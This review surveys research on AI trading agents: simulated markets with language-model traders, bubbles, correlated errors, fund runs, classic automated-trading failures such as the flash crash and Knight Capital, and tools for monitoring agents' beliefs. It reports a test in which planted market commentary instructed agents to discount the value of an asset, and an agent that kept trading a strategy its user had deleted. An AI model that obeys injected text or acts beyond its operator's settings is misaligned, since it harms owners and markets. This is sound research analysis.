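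Wang points out that live arenas trade each day only once, so researchers can't replay the market to see whether a result would happen again. Zhang and colleagues add that the models' randomness makes a single live run even less reliable. Running copies of an agent side by side helps account for that randomness. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another comparison, agents with the same prompt template ended about $3,500 apart. But the copies all trade on the same days, so even thousands of them can't show how a strategy would perform in a different market.

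An agent's choices are much easier to measure than its profits. Barton and colleagues note that they can often detect an agent's preference for certain assets within a day, but need weeks or longer to assess its returns. Thousands of positions are enough to establish that leverage did not respond to volatility, even though 69 days are too few to rule out a small trading edge.

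## Simulated markets filled with AI agents

In a live market, nobody knows what a share is worth, so it is hard to tell whether an agent that overpaid made an error or had bad luck. In a simulated market, researchers set the asset's fundamental value (what its future payments are worth today) and can change it at any time. The agents' orders also move the price. Backtests and most paper accounts lack this feedback, so they can't show what happens when many agents make the same mistake at the same time.

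### When errors do not cancel out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's order into a corrective part, which pushes the price towards the fundamental value, and a residual:

order = λ × (value − price) + residual.

Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. An agent with a λ of 1.2 typically buys 1.2 shares for each dollar of underpricing, so the $20 gap explains 24 shares. If the agent buys 27, the residual of 3 covers every other influence on the order, such as a recent trend, a shortage of cash or the tone of the news.

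The price moves with the average order. If the agents' residuals are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large market, but any part that the agents share remains. With N agents, a residual variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs of agents, the variance of the average residual is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as agents join. The second is a floor that no number of agents can lower.

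To measure the floor, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models (their appendix lists eight) the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario from each model and removed the part that the gap explained. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these values:

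| Agents | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if residuals were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 |

A crowd of any size would therefore be about as noisy as two independent agents. Ross and colleagues checked the formula on groups of two to eight models drawn from the panel's answers, but did not test it by adding agents to a market.

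Residuals were more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability by exam scores or by people's votes in blind comparisons. Sharing a developer made no clear difference, so buying agents from several companies might not lower the floor much. The reported significance levels overstate the strength of this evidence because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

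Some of the shared residual may also reflect sound judgement rather than error. The researchers removed only the response to the gap, so the residual includes responses to trends and analysts' views, which the scenarios varied on purpose. Two competent models that read the same favourable report might both be right to buy a little more. Capable models may correlate more just because they read the scenarios more consistently. The researchers also averaged five answers, which removed some of each model's own randomness, so the shared part of a single order is probably less than half.

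### Accurate signals and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Each copy received the price, its own holdings and a noisy signal of the asset's value.

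The price followed the value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. When only language models remained, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded least on the gap between price and value, with a λ of 1.15 against Gemini's 1.51. All three handled the shifts well, but the shifts were easy because the signal gave the agents a good estimate of the new value.

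In the next test, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version the commentary was generic and mixed, and the agents still tracked the value better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25% to 30% and told agents to use the lower figure. The pricing error then rose with the share of language models, and a market with no noise traders had five to seven times the error of one made up entirely of noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the value fell from 100% with generic commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

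Errors of this size are not surprising, because an agent that believed the commentary would value a $120 asset at about $94, and the market had no informed trader who could profit by buying from it. The commentary also included an instruction, so the test partly measures obedience. Every language model in a given market was a copy of the same model and read the same text, so the harm does not depend on the link between capability and correlation, and less capable models that believed the commentary would have done the same damage.

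### Bubbles around a known value

A simpler test is whether agents keep to a value they already know. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui adapted an experiment that Vernon Smith and colleagues first ran with people in the 1980s. Each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, cash earns 5%, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. The average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share is always worth 14. The agents' prompt includes this value.

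Ouyang and Sui filled each market with 20 copies of one of 14 language models. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran nearly the same experiment with six models and also with people. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error:

| Traders | Ouyang and Sui | Henning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | – |
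| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | – |
| People | – | 20.7 |

Even the worst of these models deviated only about half as much as people did. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the average price rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, as in human bubbles.

The agents also forecast prices and earned a small bonus for accuracy. They extrapolated, as language models did in the experiments without a market. After the price rose 10% in one period, their forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Their written plans suggest that many knew the price was too high. During bubbles, they more often described buying to resell at a higher price.

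Ouyang and Sui conclude that the agents' stated beliefs and trades were much more closely linked than those of human investors. The link is statistically clear but looks small. If the paper measures returns as fractions, as the size of the coefficients suggests, an agent that forecast a return 10 percentage points higher was only 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Each agent also wrote its forecast in the same reply as its order, which may have strengthened the link.

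Prompts changed the size of the bubbles. The reported figure, which appears to be the average price, was 16.96 without any added instruction. It rose to 22.28 when every agent was told to chase trends and fell to 15.44 when they were told to rely less on trends. The most effective prompt against extrapolation lowered it to 14.73, removing about three-quarters of the overpricing. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such instructions. But these prompts worked by directing agents back to a value that everyone knew, which no regulator could supply for a real share.

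### Markets that reward following the crowd

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which agents only make forecasts. Six agents forecast the next period's price, and a formula turns their forecasts into the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared forecast nearly comes true even when it is far from the fundamental value. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, so the best forecast depends on what the others expect.

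Five of 15 models produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies, with prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Four of them, including OpenAI's o3, did so in every run, and the fifth did so in 40% of runs. In the original experiment, five of six groups of people produced bubbles. Seven other models avoided bubbles but made biased forecasts. The remaining three (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) kept the price at or very near 60.

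All three accurate models showed some sign of knowing about the original experiment, published in 2008, but they could also have found the answer by dividing 3 by 0.05. Knowing the experiment does not prevent bubbles, since o3 recognised it too and still formed them. Saxena and colleagues think bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a curve but do not settle on the fundamental value. In support of this, Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every run with reasoning switched on and in none with it off.

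The accurate models did not stabilise mixed markets. When six different models traded together, about half of 50 runs produced a bubble, though only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own. Some bubbles began after 25 calm periods. When Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60, lost money and then began to follow the trend. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in the same market. Bubbles grew and burst slightly faster with Gemini than with Qwen alone, but grew more slowly with GPT-5 Mini.

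A forecast of the price can therefore be well calibrated even when the agent knows that the price is far from the value. If five other agents expect a price of 300, a forecast near 300 is correct. A tester who compared Gemini's forecasts with the value of 60 would wrongly diagnose belief drift.

### Finding a price that nobody knows

Traders in real markets have to discover the right price from one another's orders. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested this with another classic experiment, which Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price and 11 sellers a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades per round, but no agent knew this. These are the results for the fifth and final round, averaged over ten runs for each model:

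| Traders | Trades | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (1962) | 6 | 3.5% | Not reported |

The agents mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 usually did not trade until the gap between the best bid and the best offer had almost closed, and many rounds reached the 300-turn limit before that happened. A longer limit would probably have allowed more trades. The human figures also come from a single session, while the models' figures are averages, so the exact difference between people and models is uncertain. But prices among people settled steadily from round to round, and of the three models only GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern.

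### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave agents very different amounts of information about the value:

| Study | Information about the value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | A noisy signal every round | Prices tracked the value unless commentary discredited the signal |
| *Dissecting AI Trading* | The exact value | Anything from perfect pricing to large bubbles, depending on the model |
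| Henning and colleagues | Dividends, interest and the final buyback price | Mostly small errors |
| Saxena and colleagues | The average dividend and the interest rate | Bubbles, mild bias or accurate prices, depending on the model |
| Struski and colleagues | Only the agent's own limit | Scattered prices and missed trades |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's experiment, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, priced the share almost perfectly. A model's general ability does not predict its results well. The smallest model did best in the double auction, and o3 formed bubbles while some much weaker models did not.

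The design of the simulation matters at least as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was typically off by 0.7 in one version of the 14-unit market and by 4.3 in the other. The two versions used different prompts and lasted 30 and 20 periods respectively, and neither study shows which difference caused the gap. In the forecasting market, agents earned money by agreeing with the crowd, so even a model that knew the asset's value had a reason to join a bubble. A model's score in one simulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in another, and weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real exchange.

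### A run on a fund

Beliefs about other investors matter most when everyone may try to withdraw at once. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulate this situation in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published without endorsing its views. Their simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom must decide at the same time whether to redeem their shares or stay. Redeeming pays 1, while staying pays up to 2θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the strength of the fund's investments. Redemptions reduce the payoff for those who stay, because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out.

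If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else redeems but only 0.79 when the other 29 do. The two choices pay the same when 20 others redeem, so an investor should stay if fewer will redeem and redeem if more will. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77.

The researchers compared the language model DeepSeek R1 with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff in each situation and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In the basic game, the Q-learners coordinated perfectly: all of them redeemed when θ was below about 0.56, and none redeemed above it. In the middle range of θ, some of the 30 copies of R1 redeemed and others did not, even though they had identical prompts and zero randomness. Their written reasoning contained different guesses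 about what the others would do.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payment stayed the same. R1 behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learners redeemed far too often, in some cases until θ reached about 0.85.

The learning rule explains why. With θ at 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Each result moves the learner's estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, so one default lowers it from 1.6 to 1.44. Five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94, below the certain payment of 1 from redeeming. Such a run has a chance of about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. The learner then redeems whenever it isn't experimenting, and because it experiments less and less, it seldom corrects its estimate.

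Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that, once burned, never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. It closely resembles belief drift, since a run of bad luck turns the learner against an option whose odds haven't changed. An observer might mistake this for the learner detecting a crisis. A lower learning rate only delayed the problem. Paying investors 0.75 after a default instead of nothing helped much more, because each bad result then lowered the estimate less.

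Giving the investors slightly different private estimates of θ made R1 more predictable. Its copies now predicted that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below a certain level, and the share that redeemed closely matched the theory. Some copies named the branch of game theory that covers this problem, so they may have been applying a textbook solution that real investors often don't follow. Fewer copies redeemed when the prompt described the same choice without mentioning a fund. The study tested only one language model, and its copies played once without learning from experience.

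### A price change in an energy market

A simulated electricity market gives a more favourable result for language models. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates households trading surplus solar power. A household could always sell to the grid for 10 cents per kilowatt-hour or buy from it for 20, so any price in between benefited both sides. A third of the agents used GPT-5 mini, a third bid at random, and a third used a simple learner that tracked how well each price had worked and usually chose the best.

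After the simple learner had settled on its prices, it did about as well as the language model. The researchers then raised both grid prices by 7 cents, to 17 and 27 cents, and allowed no further training. The learner then did worse than random bidding, while the language model's results hardly changed.

The simple learner failed because it alone was left with the old prices. In a market made up only of simple learners, the price had settled at about 16.5 cents, which is below the new minimum of 17. The language model's prompt listed the two grid prices, and the random bidders drew from the new range. If the simple learner had stored its bids as positions within the range, 16.5 cents would have been 65% of the way up, and it would have bid about 23.5 cents after the change. The test therefore shows that a language model can immediately use an announced change, but not that it can detect a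 hidden regime shift from prices alone.

In markets made up entirely of language models, the problem was instead that the price rose without any change in supply or demand. It climbed from about 14 cents to 18 over 100 rounds, past the theoretical equilibrium of 15, and was still rising at the end. Sellers asked for slightly more because their last price had succeeded, and buyers accepted because the grid charged 20 cents. As a result, buyers' gain per unit fell from 6 cents to 2.

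Rising prices like these can look like collusion, and some algorithms do learn to collude. In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, which Anand and colleagues discuss, Q-learning traders that never communicated still earned more than they would have under competition. Informed traders profit as a group if each trades cautiously, since large orders reveal what they know. An algorithm can learn this caution by discovering that rivals retaliate, or because it avoids aggressive trading after a few bad outcomes, much like the hot stove effect. But high prices alone don't prove collusion. Struski and colleagues point out that language models may fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding.

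### What carries over to real markets

The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to real markets. The most extreme results came from markets made up entirely of language models, whereas few firms have so far given agents broad autonomy. Real markets also include people and firms with other sources of information, who would buy an asset that false commentary had made too cheap. In the bubble experiments, agents could not sell borrowed shares, so an agent that judged the price too high could do little more than sell the few shares it had.

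Other omissions make simulated markets safer than real ones. Ouyang and Sui's agents could not borrow, so a falling price never forced them to sell. With leverage, the first forced sales would lower the price and trigger more. Most of the simulations also had only one asset, so losses in one market could not spread to another. In August 2007, before language models existed, quantitative funds lost money together because they held similar positions.

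The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to real markets than the numerical results are, as the Terminal Pro agents' rush into a single token suggests. But those agents had different settings and holdings, whereas Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary. An estimate of the variance floor for a real market would need to include such differences and the agents' share of trading.

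The simulations also leave out unannounced regime shifts, the kind that matters most for a trading agent. In the bubble experiments the asset's value never changes, and in the two tests with a shift, a signal or the prompt gave the agents new figures immediately. A harder test would change the average dividend without telling the agents, so they would have to infer the new value from a noisy series of payments while other agents' orders moved the price. Researchers could then compare each agent's forecasts with those of a statistical filter given the same payments, and measure how long the whole market took to adjust.

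## Case reports of automated systems that failed

Four of the best-documented failures of automated systems in real markets took place between 2007 and 2021. None involved a language model, but each had a different fault that could also affect a trading agent. Two involved no forecasting error, so better calibration would not have helped.

| Case | Fault | Loss | Did a forecast fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
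| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Many funds held the same shares and sold them together | 5% to 30% at some leading funds | Yes, for risk, but probably not for returns |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | A selling rule ignored the price while buyers were disappearing | About $1 trillion of market value, briefly | No |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | A faulty software update restarted old code | Over $460 million | No |
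| Zillow Offers, 2021 | A company paid too much for thousands of homes | $881 million, including running costs | Yes |

### August 2007: funds with the same positions

A market-neutral fund buys shares that it expects to do well and bets against an equal value of shares that it expects to do badly, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have little effect on it. In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost between 5% and 30% in less than two weeks. Nearly all the affected funds chose their shares with computer models.

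Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. These are its returns without leverage:

| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +0.50% | +2.42% |
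| 7 August | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +0.04% |

From 7 to 9 August, the strategy lost 7.6 times the standard deviation of its three-day return, based on its 2006 volatility. But it lost only 0.43% over the whole week.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned, and closing its bets against other shares raised the prices of those. Every fund with similar positions lost money, and many reduced those positions, which moved prices further. The quality of the models hardly mattered, because if several big funds had bought shares with odd identification numbers and bet against those with even ones, a rushed sale by one of them would have hurt the others in the same way.

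In a follow-up study using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs of a first wave of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30, and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. Losses became much larger on 8 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that some high-frequency funds, which normally profit by buying from hurried sellers, had withdrawn from the market after losing money for two days.

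Leverage made the losses worse. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006 as investors put more money into trading the same patterns, so funds needed to borrow more to keep up their returns. Khandani and Lo estimate that a fund with eight times leverage in one common strategy would have lost 24% between 1 and 7 August. If it started with $100 of its own money and $800 of positions, lost $24 and then halved its leverage, it would have $76 of its own money and $304 of positions. If prices then returned to their starting levels, it would recover only about $9 and finish 15% down, while a fund that kept all its positions would break even.

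But keeping the positions would have been very dangerous if the losses had continued, and nobody could be sure on 8 August that they wouldn't. A change detector would have correctly raised an alarm that week, but a fund could not have used it to determine whether its strategy had stopped working or a competitor was selling.

The funds' forecasts of which shares would do well were probably sound, since prices recovered so quickly, but their forecasts of risk were wrong. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which are practically impossible if the standard deviation is right and returns follow a bell curve. The risk models estimated volatility from past data, which contained no episode of so many similar funds selling at once. The funds had neither a measure of how crowded their positions were nor a leverage limit low enough for them to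 survive without one. Nobody stopped the episode, which seems to have ended when the forced selling did and new buyers arrived.

Khandani and Lo inferred this account from prices and trading volumes. They had no access to the funds' records, and the strategy they simulated is far simpler than those the funds used.

### 6 May 2010: a selling rule that ignored the price

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, is the official account of the flash crash. Its summary, included in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes the events almost second by second.

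Markets were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 14:32, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. By then, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The group's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

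High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. The algorithm's sales settle at about 1,000 a minute if each contract it sells changes hands once, but at about 2,000 if each changes hands six times, even though no additional investor wants to buy.

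The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 14:45:28, and standing offers to buy dropped to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*, 2010).

The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the halt. It sold the other 40,000 over about the next six minutes, at more than twice its earlier pace, while prices were rising. The order's size therefore can't explain the crash by itself, and the lack of buyers must have mattered at least as much. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last offers before slower traders could.

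Trading in individual shares was also disrupted, because many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data and review their risks. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% above or below the shares' 14:40 prices, some at a cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, briefly erasing $1 trillion of value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

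A market-wide halt gave buyers time to return, but separate halts at many firms removed buyers while selling continued. This difference is relevant to anyone planning an off switch for trading agents.

The fund group was reducing its risk and its algorithm made no forecast, so this was not a failure of belief. The selling rule was safe only if a busy market could absorb more sales, which is usually true but was badly wrong that afternoon. A price limit or a minimum duration would have been the obvious control. Within the previous year, the same group had made a similar sale using both manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. An agent with excellent forecasts could still repeat the mistake of 2010 if it passed its orders to a simple execution algorithm.

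### August 2012: old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error in a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the causes back to 2003. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003, Knight used a router function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight left the function on its servers after that. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

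In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

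Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. This left Knight with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long in some stocks and $3.15 billion short in others.

From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff could see the account filling up, but their screen did not show the limit and lagged when volumes were high.

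Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made it worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too. The firm had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's router did not forecast the prices of the 154 shares, so even perfect forecasts would not have prevented the loss. The SEC thinks a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident. Diagnosing the fault took 45 minutes, and the first diagnosis was wrong, but an automatic limit on the firm's total position would have contained the incident even if nobody had understood the fault. A group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a competitor, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

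As at Knight, some trading agents have run software that their operators did not intend to use. One agent in the DXAP fleet kept trading on a strategy that its user had deleted, and the paper account that gained 34.5% in 2026 had been running on backup rules instead of its language models.

### 2021: Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the business depended on forecasts of what each home would sell for three to six months later (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

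In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The company at first blamed its difficulties on a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. The write-down equals about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or 8% of its average selling price.

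Zillow's failure was one of belief, specifically calibration. A company can allow for the inevitable errors in its house price forecasts if it knows how large they are. Zillow had in effect assumed that its errors would stay within a familiar range during the pandemic, when the housing market was changing fast. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) quotes Barton telling investors that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible".

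Large errors can cause losses even if a forecaster is right on average. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and a company is equally likely to offer $380,000 or $420,000. An owner who knows the value will accept only the high offer, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. If the errors were $4,000 either way, a modest fee would cover them. It is unclear from Zillow's announcement how much of its loss arose this way, but any agent that trades with better-informed people has the same problem.

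Slow feedback made the errors harder to notice. A home bought in July might not sell until the autumn or winter, and Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold. When it decided how many more to buy, it therefore did not yet know what most of its recent purchases would sell for. A limit on unsold homes would have slowed the buying until more of them had sold.

Zillow stopped the system by closing the business, but the losses continued. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, some of which were already under contract. By the following February, it had sold or agreed to sell more than 85% of its remaining homes, losing an average of about $25,000 on each home sold, before interest, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022).

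Forecast errors caused only part of the loss. In its annual results, Zillow Group reported an $881 million loss for 2021 in the division that included Zillow Offers. The write-down and the further losses the company expected total at most $569 million. The division had also lost $118 million in the first half of the year, before the write-down. The explanation comes from the company's management, for whom blaming an unpredictable market is more comfortable than blaming their own decision to buy homes so quickly.

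### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

These four cases are public because they were large. Regulators investigated two of them, Zillow had to report its results to shareholders, and newspapers covered the losses of 2007. Systems that work well are rarely written about, and firms have little reason to publish small failures.

Knight Capital had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in its system after a weekend exercise and used them to quote prices on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not review whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC described the episode in its order on a much larger loss Knight suffered ten months later. Without that loss, outsiders might never have learned the details.

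The flash crash is the case that comes closest to allowing a comparison with successes. In the year before it, traders made only two other one-day sales of E-minis that were as large. Neither is known to have caused a crash, so one of the three sales went badly. With so few sales, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 1% to 91%. The sales also differed in method and market conditions.

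Case reports are also biased towards sudden failures. Knight's loss had a date, a cause and a responsible firm, so investigators could reconstruct it. If an agent's notes gradually made its forecasts too optimistic and cost its owner 2% a year, no single day would stand out, and the owner would probably blame the market. The lack of famous cases of belief drift is therefore very weak evidence that it is rare or harmless.

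## Tests of methods that monitor and limit an agent

Before an agent places an order, its operator can use software to correct the forecast, attach a margin of error to it, compare it with other models' answers or cap the size of the trade. Researchers have tested most of these methods on past data, though often with statistical forecasters or index funds instead of language-model agents.

### Filtering a model's view of the market

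Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, uses a language model only to judge the current regime. The model uses market evidence to assign probabilities to four regimes: risk-on (investors are willing to take risks), neutral, risk-off and crisis. A filter then adjusts the previous probabilities for the chance that the regime has changed since, which gives a prior for each regime. It multiplies each prior by the model's probability for that regime raised to a power between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. A power below 1 "tempers" the model's answer, so an overconfident one has less effect.

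Suppose there are only two regimes, normal and crisis. The prior chance of a crisis is 5%, and the model says 80%. Without tempering, the filter multiplies 0.05 by 0.80 for the crisis and 0.95 by 0.20 for normal conditions, which gives 0.04 and 0.19. The chance of a crisis is therefore 0.04/0.23, or 17%. With a power of 0.5, it is about 10%. If the model says 80% every day, and the filter makes no allowance for overnight changes of regime, the chance of a crisis rises as follows:

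| Day | Untempered | Power of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% |
| 3 | 77% | 30% |
| 4 | 93% | 46% |
| 5 | 98% | 63% |

Tempering protects the agent from one bad answer, but if the crisis is real, the agent takes five days instead of three to consider it more likely than not.

The filter also counts each answer as new evidence, even if the model has been given the same news all week. The same double-counting can make an agent's notes misleading, and tempering only slows it. The model's answer may also already reflect how rare crises are, in which case the filter counts that rarity twice. If the prior is 5% and the model's answer is also 5%, the untempered filter returns 0.3%, even though the two match. Dixon's lowest reported crisis probability is about 2 in 100 million, which is far too confident for any market.

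Dixon tested the filter on a strategy that moves between fully owning an S&P 500 fund in a risk-on regime and betting fully against it in a crisis. It returned 4.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.41 and a maximum drawdown of 9.0%. Dixon gives no benchmark. The average probabilities imply that the strategy had about 36% of its money in the fund on average, which could explain the small drawdown even if the strategy had no skill at timing.

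The stated period is 2021 to 2025, but the reported share of days in each regime cannot come from five full years of daily data. The shares fit a sample of 269 days, and the events Dixon discusses all took place in 2025. Even over five years, a Sharpe ratio of 0.41 would give a t-statistic of only 0.9.

### A risk score that misses confident mistakes

Dixon also monitors the filtered beliefs with two measures. Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is, from 0 when it is sure of one regime to 1 when it considers all four equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive beliefs measures belief movement, which Dixon calls drift. The risk score, Belief-at-Risk, combines them with recent losses:

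risk = entropy × (1 + belief movement) × average loss on the worst 5% of the last 60 days.

In Dixon's test, the score was highest between March and June 2025, when American tariffs and then fighting between Israel and Iran unsettled markets. But the formula has a serious flaw. As the agent becomes certain, entropy falls to zero and pulls the score down with it. Suppose the average loss on the worst days is 3% and neither of two agents has changed its beliefs since yesterday. The first gives the four regimes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so it puts 35% of its account in the fund and has a risk score of 2.8%. The second is 99.9% sure of a risk-on regime, so it puts almost all of its account in the fund and has a score of 0.02%. If a crisis has begun, the second agent will lose nearly three times as much as the first, even though its score is about 140 times lower.

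Dixon writes that a confident agent with a wrong model can be high-risk, but the formula does not reflect this. Comparing the agent's past forecast probabilities with outcomes would reveal the error. Dixon recommends the Brier score for this comparison but does not report one.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves that no combination of a fixed model's per-prediction uncertainty scores can detect a market change better than chance if the model's inputs look the same as before. Suppose a model has learned that companies with fast-growing sales tend to outperform, and the market then starts to favour those with slow-growing sales. If the companies' figures look the same as before, the model will produce the same forecasts with the same uncertainty.

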